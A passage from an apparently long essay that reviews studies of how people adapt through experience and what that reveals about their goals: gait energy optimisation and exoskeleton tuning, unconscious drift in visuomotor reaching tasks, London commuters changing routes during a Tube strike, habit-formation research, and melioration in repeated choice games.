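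Wong and colleagues suspect that people couldn't tell which change was saving energy. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A step on a hilly path can differ from the last one in speed, width, slope and many other ways, whereas on a level treadmill with a metronome almost everything but step frequency stays the same. Twenty minutes may also be too short. A stronger incentive doesn't seem to be enough, since Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, found that a steeper cost curve didn't trigger adaptation either. McAllister and colleagues also report weaker evidence of adaptation when researchers changed the cost curve more dramatically, with forces at the waist.

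In other cases, people seem to want something other than to save energy. Cyclists on a stationary bike chose to pedal at roughly twice the most economical rate, though this used only about 5 per cent more energy. On longer rides, the preferred and most economical rates begin to converge. In another experiment reviewed by McAllister and colleagues, people chose to walk uphill, which uses more energy overall, rather than walk in a crouch, which tires particular muscles.

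These results may mean that people learn from a signal that usually, but not always, matches energy use. Nobody knows how the body senses its energy use. The signal might be the level of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. To test this, researchers adjusted the air people breathed according to their step frequency, so that their blood gases changed as if an unusual frequency used the least energy. People breathed harder and felt more exertion at their usual frequency, but they kept to it. The signal might also be muscle activity, which normally rises and falls with energy use, but people who minimised muscle activity would choose the hill over the crouch.

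A split-belt treadmill has a separate belt for each leg, and the two can run at different speeds. People start with uneven steps and gradually make them equal, using less energy as they do so. *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs* (Sánchez, Park and Finley, 2017) suggests that equal steps still don't use the least energy, although it was natural to think they did. Thirty people walked with seven degrees of unevenness while one belt moved three times as fast as the other. Equal steps used 0.66 watts per kilogram more than ordinary walking with the same visual guidance, while each person's lowest-energy pattern used on average only 0.40 more. Picking the lowest of seven noisy measurements exaggerates this gap, but the lowest-energy pattern usually had a longer step on the fast belt, more often than chance would explain.

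People who end up with equal steps may therefore have moved in the right direction but stopped too early. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (Poggensee and Collins, 2024) suggests something similar about exoskeletons. Because people take so long to learn to use them, gaits recorded early on may be better than similar gaits without being the best overall.

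### Stability, time and comfort

The usual reply to these exceptions is that people also want to stay upright, arrive on time and be comfortable, which is obviously true. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people walking downhill used less energy when told to relax. A computer model suggests that the relaxed gait is less stable, which is an independent reason to avoid it.

But we can always add such a reason afterwards. If someone walks at 108 steps per minute when 102 would use 8 per cent less energy, we can say that 108 is comfortable enough to be worth the extra energy. Any gait can be made to count as the best if we can choose the value of comfort to fit the result.

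The knee exoskeleton experiments, however, can test this explanation. Under the same resistance, the same people first kept their usual step frequency, then switched to a gait that used less energy after 15 minutes of exploration. In the 2019 experiment, everyone had also practised slow steps before the resistance came on, so slow steps were already familiar. If people had kept their usual frequency because they valued its comfort more than the energy, briefly experiencing a lower-energy gait shouldn't have changed their choice. More likely, they hadn't discovered that another gait used less energy. Wong and colleagues didn't lead their outdoor walkers through the lower-energy gait and then let them choose, so their results can't distinguish ignorance of that gait from a preference for something else.

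Sánchez and colleagues found that equal steps minimise the sum of energy use and the forces with which the legs brake and push off. But they tried this combination after finding that equal steps did not clearly minimise either measure alone. It is reasonable to hypothesise that people minimise the combination, but the hypothesis needs to predict their behaviour in a new task before it counts as an explanation.

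There is a milder version of this problem in Carlisle and Kuo (2023), *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*. Their model minimises energy plus a penalty for each second, and it reproduces how people gradually speed up and slow down on a short walk. The model can explain fast walkers with a high penalty and slow walkers with a low one. The journal's reviewers objected that the researchers would have to vary the penalties for energy and time separately to show that people save both.

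Baker, Long and Srinivasan (2025), in *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures*, set the travel time themselves, so they didn't have to guess how people weigh time against energy. They asked 14 people to cover 800 or 2,400 metres in an exact number of minutes. When the required average speed was between a comfortable walk and a run, walking part of the way and running the rest used the least energy. People mixed the two in 90 per cent of trials, so the model passed a test it could have failed. It predicts speed much less precisely, because a wide range of speeds uses within 1 or 2 per cent of the minimum energy. The exact speed a person chooses is therefore weak evidence about what they are trying to achieve.

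### Tuning an exoskeleton for its wearer

Some exoskeletons make walking easier by helping the ankle push off. Engineers tune them to each wearer through human-in-the-loop optimisation. The machine applies a pattern of assistance for a couple of minutes, measures a result such as energy use, and then tests new patterns based on those that worked best. In data that Poggensee and Collins analyse, ten people needed about 109 minutes of walking to adapt to the device. A standard pattern of assistance then cut their energy use by 28 to 31 per cent compared with wearing the device unpowered. A personally tuned pattern cut it by 39 per cent for the five people who also received one.

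McAllister and colleagues cite estimates that wearers' own adaptation accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the energy saved. If a machine tests a pattern before the wearer has adapted to it, the measurement partly reflects the wearer's inexperience.

Tuning also improves only what the engineers measure. When researchers tuned exoskeletons for walking speed alone, energy use ended up anywhere from 31 per cent lower to 78 per cent higher than in normal walking. Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, who mention that result, therefore tuned for both speed and energy use. Their cost function, a rule that gives each pattern a number where lower is better, was

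cost = (time per metre ÷ normal time per metre)² + (energy rate ÷ normal energy rate)²

Normal walking scores 1 + 1 = 2. A pattern that cuts the time by 30 per cent but raises the energy rate by 30 per cent scores 0.49 + 1.69 = 2.18, so the machine rejects it. Ten people over 65 each tried 96 patterns. With the tuned assistance, they chose to walk 8 per cent faster and used energy at a 19 per cent lower rate than when the exoskeleton applied no force. But the equal weighting of time and energy was the researchers' guess. Lakmazaheri and colleagues say nobody knows how much older people value speed relative to energy when they walk in an exoskeleton.

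A designer could instead tune the device to the wearer's preference, by letting them turn a dial or say which of two patterns they like better. This would account for a sore knee or a fear of falling, which a breathing mask doesn't measure. However, new wearers would be judging patterns they hadn't yet learned to use. They might settle for the first tolerable one, much as most of Selinger and colleagues' walkers kept to a gait that no longer used the least energy.

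A designer could also combine the two methods. The machine could find several patterns that save energy, give the wearer enough time to adapt to each, and then let them control the dial. If the wearer still rejected the pattern that used the least energy, the designer would have good reason to think the wearer wanted something other than to save energy.

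## Reaching: automatic learning that pulls the hand off target

People on a treadmill can shift to a gait that saves energy without knowing it. When people reach for something, equally unconscious learning can make them miss. Reaching is also easier to judge than walking because the goal is known. Volunteers try to hit the target an experimenter gives them, and the size of the miss shows how well they did.

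Much of the evidence comes from a task called visuomotor rotation. The volunteer moves a hand they can't see, and at first a cursor on a screen shows where it is. Then the experimenter rotates the cursor's path relative to the hand's, say by 45 degrees anticlockwise. If the target is at twelve o'clock and the volunteer moves straight towards it, the cursor heads for half past ten. To hit the target, the volunteer has to move towards half past one.

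People who get no explanation gradually learn to do this. Some of what they learn is automatic. When the experimenter turns the rotation off and asks them to reach straight for the target, their hands still veer clockwise for a while. Researchers call this leftover error an aftereffect.

### Getting worse with practice

In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) asked what would happen if people were told the answer and so didn't need to learn it. Volunteers moved a cursor by bending the wrist. Eight targets, spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle, stayed visible throughout. The volunteers made two movements with the rotation on and missed by about 45 degrees both times. The researchers then explained the rotation and told them to cancel it by aiming for the next target clockwise.

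This immediately cut errors to nearly zero. But as people carried on, the cursor landed further from the target they were trying to hit and closer to the neighbour they were aiming at. In interviews afterwards, they all said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none knew the cause.

After the rotation was removed, their hands at first still went about 18 degrees off course. This wasn't just a habit of aiming to one side, because when they had aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation, they could go back to normal within one movement. Knowing the trick didn't slow the automatic learning. Over the first 24 movements, they learned about as fast as a comparison group who had been left to work things out for themselves.

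An observer who relied on revealed adaptation would wrongly conclude that the person wants to hit the neighbouring target, because that goal best explains the cursor's steady movement towards it. It would fit the early movements well, just as a taste for butter perfectly fitted the updates of the man teaching himself to cook. Here the observer could have avoided the mistake by asking the person what they were aiming for.

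### The gap that automatic learning closes

We can explain the drift by separating two errors. The target error is the gap between the cursor and the target, and the aiming error is the gap between the cursor and where the person aimed. Mazzoni and Krakauer propose that the brain predicts where a movement will send the cursor, and that automatic learning, or recalibration, reduces the difference between that prediction and what the person sees. On this account, recalibration learns from the aiming error.

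Let x be the number of degrees by which recalibration has turned the hand clockwise. Someone who aims 45 degrees clockwise of the target moves their hand 45 + x degrees clockwise, and the rotation turns the cursor back 45 degrees. The cursor therefore lands x degrees from the target and 45 − x degrees from the aim. As recalibration reduces the aiming error from its initial 45 degrees, it increases the target error from 0 by the same amount.

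Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, turned this idea into what they call a setpoint model. A setpoint, in engineering, is the value that a controller tries to hold, such as the temperature on a thermostat. Here it is the place the person aims for:

xₙ₊₁ = A·xₙ + B·(45 − xₙ)

A is the share of past learning that survives from one movement to the next, and B is the learning rate. If nothing is forgotten (A = 1) and B is 0.02, the first movement adds 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 degrees of drift. The second adds 0.02 × 44.1, or about 0.88, and so on. If the person never changes their aim, the drift after n movements is

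45 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

That gives about 8 degrees after 10 movements and 29 degrees after 50. After 320 movements it is almost exactly 45 degrees, and the cursor lands on the wrong target nearly every time.

Taylor and Ivry then had 30 people make 320 movements each, nearly four times as many as in the earlier experiment. They divided them into three groups of 10, which differed only in what happened to the circles marking the neighbouring locations. Average errors, in degrees, were as follows:

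| Neighbouring circles | Largest drift | Error at the end | Aftereffect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 14.8 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Vanished as the hand set off | 10.0 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| Absent | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

Nobody drifted anywhere near 45 degrees. The group that could always see the circles drifted furthest. Its drift peaked after about 64 movements, by which point the simple model predicts 33 degrees of drift. The group then improved and was back on target by the end. Forgetting explains part of the shortfall. With the values that best fit the data (A = 0.991 and B = 0.012), even a person who never changed their aim would level off at about 26 degrees.

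To account for the rest, Taylor and Ivry revised the model so that people also shift their aim a little after each movement to reduce the target error. These shifts have hardly any effect while the error is small, but become important as the drift grows. Two people in the group with visible circles changed course abruptly, and the other eight did so gradually.

Changing the aim doesn't stop the recalibration. Suppose recalibration has reached 10 degrees and the person now aims 35 degrees clockwise instead of 45. The hand goes to 45 and the cursor hits the target, but the cursor is still 35 degrees from where the person aimed, just as it was before they changed their aim. Recalibration therefore continues, and the person has to keep adjusting their aim. The aftereffect should then be larger than the drift was, and it was clearly larger in two of the three groups. The first group's aftereffect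 of 19 degrees also suggests that people in that group ended up aiming only about 26 degrees to the side. Taylor and Ivry didn't measure where people aimed, but a few people said afterwards that they had picked a spot between the two circles.

Removing the circles eliminated most of the drift. According to the model, this happened because the circles had given people a definite place to compare the cursor with. Without them, people were less sure where they had aimed, so the aiming error had less influence.

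### Whether the target has any pull of its own

Krakauer and other researchers later returned to the 2006 data and found that the aiming error could not fully explain them. In *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022) point out that people who had been told the trick learned as fast as the others at first but levelled off sooner. They were still using the trick. When the researchers told them to stop, the direction of their movements changed by 47.8 degrees, about what you would expect if they had been aiming at the neighbouring target all along.

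Albert and colleagues suggest that recalibration responds to both targets. After 10 degrees of drift, the cursor is 35 degrees short of the neighbouring target, an error that pulls the hand further clockwise, and 10 degrees past the real target, an error that pulls it back. If both errors counted equally and nothing were forgotten, the drift would stop halfway, at 22.5 degrees. A similar model fits both groups with the same learning and forgetting rates.

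If this is right, automatic learning does take some account of what the person is trying to hit, but not enough to keep them on target. The reanalysis relies on aftereffects that the 2006 experiment didn't measure in the way that is now standard, and Albert and colleagues say new experiments should test it.

### Following a cursor that people try to ignore

In the experiments so far, people had a reason to watch the cursor. *Characteristics of Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation Revealed by Task-irrelevant Clamped Feedback* (Morehead, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that removes that reason. The cursor moves outward with the hand, but always at the same angle to the target, whichever direction the hand goes. The experimenter explains that the person can't control the cursor's direction and asks them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. The person therefore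 does best by continuing to reach as before.

People still drift unintentionally in the direction opposite to the false cursor. In *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*, Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018) tested 96 people with cursors that were between 0 and 45 degrees off. Every group drifted except the one whose cursor went straight to the target. Larger errors produced faster drift only up to about 4.4 degrees.

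In a longer experiment, 30 people saw a cursor that was off by 1.75, 3.5 or 15 degrees. After 160 rounds of eight reaches, all three groups had an aftereffect of about 25 degrees. In the 1.75-degree group, the aftereffect was about 14 times the size of the error, even though the cursor still overlapped the target.

The standard model does not predict these equal endpoints. When the error never shrinks, drift should stop where forgetting cancels new learning, at B × error ÷ (1 − A). If A and B are fixed, a 15-degree error should push people more than eight times as far as a 1.75-degree one. Since both errors pushed people the same distance, something other than the size of the error must set the limit.

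The limit may depend on where people feel their hand to be. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a review, notes that drift in these experiments usually levels off between 15 and 25 degrees, and that seeing a displaced cursor shifts the felt position of the hand towards it. A person who reaches straight for the target then feels that they have gone slightly wrong. On this theory, learning continues until the hand feels as if it is on the target, when it is actually well to one side. People's sense of having reached accurately would then not protect them from this drift, though Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational.

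In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people move a cursor by pushing on a fixed handle, so the hand stayed still and its felt position gave no information about the target. When the cursor was 15 degrees off, the direction of their push drifted by 40.8 degrees on average, compared with only 11.9 degrees for people who made real reaches with the same display. Feedback from the moving hand seems to limit drift, but drift occurs without it. Szarka and colleagues add that people who have lost their sense of limb position recalibrate about as much as anyone else.

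Practice doesn't remove the limit on automatic learning. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) had people train with a rotation on five consecutive days, and this learning still levelled off.

The amount of drift also depends on what else a person is doing. In *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026) showed 72 people an irrelevant cursor that was 45 degrees off. Some also had to count certain coloured letters that flashed up during each reach. People who counted drifted slightly faster at first than those who only reached, but the two groups ended at about the same level (11.2 and 10.7 degrees). A third group, who heard after each reach whether they had counted correctly, ended at 14.0 degrees.

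Liddy and colleagues estimate a 93 per cent probability that this last group drifted further than the people who only reached. They recruited the group separately for a second experiment, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups. People who counted more accurately didn't drift more or less than others, and the researchers suspect that the extra task made people more alert in general. Drift varied much more between individuals than between groups. In the first experiment, final drift ranged from 0.4 to 27.3 degrees among people who were all told to ignore the cursor.

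### An unconscious process that does serve the goal

Unconscious learning can serve people's goals, as conscious learning does. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a second unconscious process, implicit aiming, which changes where people aim in order to hit the target.

To separate it from recalibration, the researchers waited until 1.5 seconds after each movement to show the cursor, a delay that almost eliminates recalibration. They increased the rotation in half-degree steps, up to 70 degrees, and later reduced it. People kept the cursor close to the target throughout. At three points, the researchers hid the cursor and told people to drop any strategy and move directly to the target. Their hands still went 10 to 14 degrees to the side. The same people had shown almost no aftereffect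 following a sudden 70-degree rotation, so they could evidently drop a strategy when they knew they were using one.

Wang and colleagues think people were unsure what caused their misses. Someone who misses because the display has been altered should stop compensating when the alteration ends, but someone whose own arm has become biased should keep compensating. The researchers tested this by changing only what they told people beforehand. They told one group that the display would rotate, and another that people's sense of where their hand is can drift. Compared with the original experiment, the aftereffect was 6.4 degrees smaller in the first group and 9.2 degrees larger in the second.

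Implicit aiming also differs from recalibration in that it appears only when people are trying to hit the target with the cursor. When Wang and colleagues combined the delay with a false cursor that people were supposed to ignore, people didn't adapt. Implicit aiming is also faster the second time people meet the same rotation, whereas recalibration is slower.

An unconscious change may be a response to the person's goal or to a mismatch unrelated to it, and the hand moves in much the same way in both cases. An experimenter can tell them apart by delaying the cursor or changing the instructions, but not just by watching. Wang and colleagues measured each process under conditions meant to isolate it, and they don't yet know how much each contributes when both are at work. Some of the target's influence that Albert and colleagues attribute to recalibration might be implicit aiming.

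### Is the fault in the learning or in the display?

One objection is that people didn't evolve to reach with a hidden hand and a false cursor. *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* (2025) lists more typical occasions for adjusting a movement, such as wearing new glasses, lifting a cup that is heavier than it looks, or using tired muscles. People normally aim at the target in these cases, so the aiming error and the target error are the same. If a tired arm goes 5 degrees to the left of where the person aimed, it also misses the target by 5 degrees, and correcting either error corrects the other.

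This is a good reply because it explains why a process that ignores the goal could still serve people well almost all the time. Fatigue builds up slowly, and a tennis player who had to notice it and work out a strategy would lose a lot of points first. Even deliberately aiming off target is probably safe in some cases. A golfer who aims left of the flag to allow for the wind sees the ball land several seconds later, and in the laboratory a 1.5-second delay is enough to suppress recalibration.

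The drift could also have helped. A person hits the target whenever their aim and their recalibration add up to 45 degrees. They can aim 45 degrees to the side with no recalibration, or recalibrate fully and aim straight at the target, which would be easier. Recalibration was moving Mazzoni and Krakauer's volunteers towards this easier solution, but it made them miss because they kept aiming where the researchers had told them to. It would have helped them if they had moved their aim back towards the target as they recalibrated.

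But this defence doesn't cover the false cursor, where recalibration couldn't reduce the error and people would have done better not to learn. It also relies on people noticing that they are missing and adjusting their aim. In Taylor and Ivry's experiment, the people who could always see the circles adjusted only after drifting by 15 degrees. The people whose circles vanished drifted less, and perhaps for that reason never fully corrected it. After 320 attempts at a visible target, they were still missing by about 6 degrees.

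## Commuting and habit: staying with a worse route

A commuter on a slow route still gets to work, and the journey doesn't show how long another route would have taken. This differs from reaching for a target, where people can see when they miss. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) examines what happened when a strike made London commuters try other routes.

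### Two days without the usual train

On the evening of 4 February 2014, staff on the London Underground began a 48-hour strike over plans to close ticket offices and cut jobs. 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike. The others stayed open, so many people could still get to work by train if they changed their route. By the morning of 7 February, service was back to normal.

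Most passengers paid with an Oyster card, which records where and when each journey starts and ends. In their 2015 working paper, Larcom and colleagues followed 18,113 cards whose owners had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day over four weeks, and on at least one day of the strike. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the pair of stations that person had used most often before the strike. The economist Paul Ormerod writes in *Mind the gap* that the published version covers nearly 100,000 commuters.

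Travel patterns can shift for reasons unrelated to a strike, so the researchers compared the change among commuters affected by the strike with the change among the rest, a method called difference in differences. They first counted people as affected if they had changed their usual journey during the strike. After the strike, the share of mornings on which people made their usual journey fell by 1.1 percentage points among unaffected commuters and by 6.8 points among affected ones. The difference of 5.7 points is the estimated effect of the strike.

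Someone who started a new job that week would also count as affected, and would keep the new journey without having discovered anything. So Larcom and colleagues also tried counting only people whose usual first or last station had closed as affected, and the effect shrank to 0.9 points. But the cards don't record where people change trains, so this definition wrongly counts people as unaffected if only their connecting station closed. A third definition, based on unusually long or short journeys during the strike, gave effects of 1 to 2 points.

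The researchers also looked at people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, the last working day in the data, the share making a different journey was between 1.2 and 5.4 percentage points higher among affected commuters, depending on the definition. Larcom and colleagues prefer the highest figure and say in *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015) that around one in 20 people stuck with their new routes, but the true share may be lower. The records end eight days after the strike, too soon to show whether people kept their new routes permanently.

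One commuter had always travelled to Canary Wharf from Sydenham. During the strike this person started from Elverson Road instead, then alternated between the two stations for a few days before settling on Elverson Road. The two-day strike was probably too short to form a new habit, and the old route was available again, so this person probably preferred the new route.

Compared with the others, affected commuters cut an average of about 20 seconds from a 32-minute journey, including those who went back to their old route. If the one in 20 who switched accounted for the whole gain, they saved an average of nearly seven minutes per trip. Some may also have found a quieter train or a more pleasant walk, which the cards don't record.

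### Whether it was worth looking

Many commuters seem not to have known about the better routes. The Underground map shows the order of stations clearly but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet people pay to take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues measured how badly the map distorts the area around each station. In most of their comparisons, affected commuters in the more distorted areas were less likely to return to their usual station. There was also some evidence that people on slow lines were more likely to switch.

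An economist could reply that it is sometimes sensible not to know. Trying a new route takes effort and might make you late. In the standard theory of search, a person should keep trying new options until the cost of one more trial, c, equals what they expect to gain from it:

c = ∫ (x − z) dF(x), taken over all x greater than z

Here z is the value of the current route, x is the value of the untried one, and F describes how likely each value of x is. Only values above z count, because a traveller who dislikes the new route can go back. If a route has a one-in-20 chance of being worth £1,000 more than the current one over the coming years, trying it is worth £50, even though it will probably be no better.

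To put a number on c, Larcom and colleagues started from an estimate that people value cutting 44 minutes from a daily commute as much as 35 per cent of their income, or about £760 a month for a Londoner who took home about £26,000 a year. The average saving after the strike was 40 seconds a day, one sixty-sixth of 44 minutes, so it was worth about £11.50 a month. Assuming that the saving lasts four years, and allowing for weekends and people's preference for sooner gains, they valued it at roughly £380 in total. Search costs could justify the old routes only if trying a new one for a single day cost a commuter more than that.

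The £380 figure is generous, since 40 seconds a day adds up to less than 12 hours over four years, which works out at more than £30 an hour. At £10 an hour, the trial would still be worth about £100, which seems a lot for one morning's inconvenience. The published paper concludes more cautiously that search costs "alone are unlikely to explain" the behaviour.

The calculation assumes that commuters had accurate expectations about untried routes. If they were too pessimistic, keeping their usual route may have seemed sensible. They may also have accepted the first route that was good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Larcom and colleagues think commuters did this and explored too little. Most walkers in the knee exoskeletons likewise kept their usual gait until someone led them through a better one.

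The strike added 4.5 minutes to the average affected trip, or 18 minutes over two days of travelling both ways. Saving 40 seconds a day afterwards, the average commuter would recover that time in 27 working days. But these are averages, and only a few commuters found a better route, while nearly everyone lost time. Larcom and colleagues suggest that journey-planning apps could encourage people to experiment without closing any stations.

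### How a response can outlast its value

Even someone who knows about a better route may take the old one out of habit. In psychology, a habit involves an association in memory between an action and the setting in which a person has repeated it (Carden and Wood, 2018). A woman might start buying coffee at the station because she is tired in the mornings. After a few months, walking past the kiosk may be enough to make her join the queue, even when she has slept well.

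Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for building work. He soon notices his mistake and walks to another door. According to most accounts of habit, the familiar surroundings prompted the action directly, and he did not need to want anything from it.

To see how long habits take to form, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in the same context, such as after breakfast. For 12 weeks, the volunteers reported whether they had done it and how automatic it felt. Automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers could fit a curve to 62 people's scores, and the fit was good for 39. They estimated that people took between 18 and 254 days to get 95 per cent of the way to their own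 plateau. Missing one day made no real difference to how the habit formed.

The popular claim that a habit takes 66 days comes from this study. *How Long Does It Take to Form a Habit?*, in The Behavioral Scientist, points out that 66 days was the median for the 39 people whose curves fitted well. If the curve is a simple exponential that starts from zero, a person who needs 66 days to get 95 per cent of the way is halfway there after about 15 days. The longest estimates are extrapolations, because the study lasted only 84 days. The study also relied on people to judge how automatic their own behaviour was, a weakness noted in The Psychologist.

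A more objective test is outcome devaluation. Researchers train an animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food. They then make the reward unattractive, perhaps by letting the animal eat its fill, and return the lever. If the animal stops pressing, it had been pressing to get the food, but if it continues, the researchers call the pressing a habit.

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people at a cinema either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less when it was stale, but those who usually ate it there ate as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they didn't like it. When people watched music videos in a meeting room instead, even those with the habit ate less of the stale popcorn. An observer who counted only what the habitual eaters ate in the cinema would have concluded that they didn't mind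 stale popcorn.

### Why habits are hard to produce in a laboratory

If repetition creates habits, people who have practised a response for longer should find it harder to stop once the reward has lost its value. A 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues found this pattern. People pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days of training kept pressing.

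Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits, and two later replications of the snack experiment also failed. Many people in these replications kept pressing for the snack they had eaten, but they were about as likely to do so after one day of training as after three. Some researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

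Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. Someone who is full may still want to earn a snack for later, or may press keys because there is nothing else to do. In their version, with 107 people, the devalued outcome cost money, so people had no reason to collect it. Again, extra training had no effect on how far people cut back. Of the 36 people who changed their behaviour relatively little, only 12 had trained for three days, while 24 had trained for one. These 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the other participants did. Some had probably misunderstood the instructions and were still pursuing something they thought they wanted.

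Another standard test keeps the reward the same and changes what earns it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) first gave people coins 60 per cent of the time when they pressed a key and never when they didn't. Later, pressing still earned coins 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing earned them 90 per cent of the time. In the first of three experiments, people more than halved their rate of pressing, from 0.88 to 0.36 presses per second for one response and from 0.90 to 0.38 for a response they had practised four times as much. None of the experiments found that extra practice made people more habitual.

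People could still have habits despite these results. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that people form habits but usually override them before acting. They had 22 people practise pressing a particular key for each of four unfamiliar symbols, 4,000 times over four days. Then they swapped the keys for two of the symbols. People learned the new rule in about 44 attempts, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so there was no sign of a habit at this point.

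The researchers next had people respond exactly when a tone sounded, and varied how long before the tone the symbol appeared. When people had between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. In the researchers' model, the brain prepares the habitual response first and replaces it when the correct one is ready. If the habitual response is ready after 0.3 seconds and the correct one after 0.6, someone who has to act at 0.45 seconds will press the old key.

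Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found the same pattern after six days of training. When people had less than half a second to respond, they were right 89 per cent of the time if the rule hadn't changed and 64 per cent if it had. A separate group took a devaluation test under the same time pressure. With extra time, the first group's habit score (where 0 means no sign of habit) fell from 0.50 to 0.10, but the second group's fell only from 0.38 to 0.32.

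Part of the reason may be that people in the second group had partly forgotten which outcome went with each picture they responded to. Their accuracy on a quiz about this fell from 93 to 79 per cent over the week, and those who remembered less tended to look more habitual. So even behaviour that passes the standard test for a habit may come from someone pursuing a goal with the wrong information.

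Laboratory training may also be too short. Three days is far less than the 66 that Lally and colleagues' typical volunteer needed, and cinema-goers have had years to get used to eating popcorn. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment in which Du and Haith (2025) found that well-practised responses were harder to withhold only when the responses used associations learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Real habits may therefore be stronger than most experiments suggest. But people seem quite good at overriding habits when they have time to think and know what they want, so habit is a weak explanation for someone taking a slow route for years.

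### What unchanged behaviour can mean

A man who has driven to work the same way for five years may have tried the other roads and liked this one best. Or he may take it out of habit, not know there is a quicker road, or know about the quicker road and think learning it isn't worth the trouble. His driving looks the same in all four cases. Because it hasn't changed, there is no direction of change from which an observer could infer what he wants.

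The last explanation is easy to mistake for inertia. If a new keyboard layout would save a typist five minutes a week but take ten hours of practice to learn, she would have to use it for 120 weeks to make up the time. If she retires next year, she is right to keep her old layout.

An observer can tell these cases apart only by asking the person or changing something. If the man switches as soon as a friend mentions the quicker road, he probably didn't know about it. If he intends to switch but keeps taking the old route when he is in a hurry, that suggests a habit. If he switches only after someone gives him a satnav, the effort of learning the way may have put him off. If he drives the quicker road for a week and then goes back, he may value something about the old one other than speed.

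That last inference depends on commuters having had a fair chance to try the alternatives. Most of the affected London commuters went back to their usual journeys, but they had tried the alternatives when trains were crowded and infrequent. Some may have rejected a route that would have been better on a normal day. Those who kept a new route despite those conditions gave stronger evidence of what they preferred.

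Each morning that commuters took the old route should also not count as further evidence that they preferred it. Beshears and colleagues argue that choices made after long experience deserve more weight, and many of these commuters had plenty of experience. But if they had only ever tried one route, another five years on it would not have given them any experience of the alternatives.

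## Repeated choices with feedback: how experience can mislead

London's commuters couldn't see how long the routes they never took would have been. In a laboratory, people can choose between the same two buttons hundreds of times and see a payoff after every choice. Experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which choice is best and can measure whether people move toward it. The players are there to earn points or money, so payoff is a fair measure of their interests. Experience often guides people well under these conditions, but in some games it leads them steadily toward the worst choice available.

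### An option that always pays more

Suppose a game has two buttons, A and B, and x is the share of a player's last ten choices that went to A. A gives 7 − 5x points and B gives 5 − 5x, so A gives 2 points more than B whatever x is. But someone who always presses A has x = 1 and earns 2 points a round, while someone who always presses B has x = 0 and earns 5.

This happens because each press of A lowers both payoffs for the next ten rounds. A player who has pressed only B and now presses A once gets 7 points instead of 5. For the next ten rounds x is 0.1 higher than it would have been, which costs half a point a round, or 5 points in total. The press therefore gains 2 points and loses 5. Over a long game, a player who presses A a share x of the time earns on average

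x(7 − 5x) + (1 − x)(5 − 5x) = 5 − 3x

points a round, so pressing A more often always lowers earnings.

Switching back to B is also hard. A player who has been pressing only A and tries B gets 0 points instead of 2. If they keep pressing B, they get 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, then 2, and the sixth press is the first to earn more than 2. They need nine rounds to make up the points they lost, and in each of those rounds A would have earned them 2 points more.

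In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) develop a theory of how people get into this position. Melioration means moving toward whichever option is more rewarding now and ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. The ignored effect is an internality, a harm or benefit that a person's choice brings to their later self and that they fail to weigh when choosing. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that repeated choices, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, can lead to results that are predictably bad by people's own preferences. Researchers have also used melioration to explain addiction.

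Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, give the example of someone who can eat free hamburgers or free caviar. Hamburgers always taste the same to them, but caviar is less appealing when they have eaten a lot of it recently. A meliorator eats caviar until they enjoy it no more than a hamburger, and so loses the extra pleasure it gave when they ate it less often.

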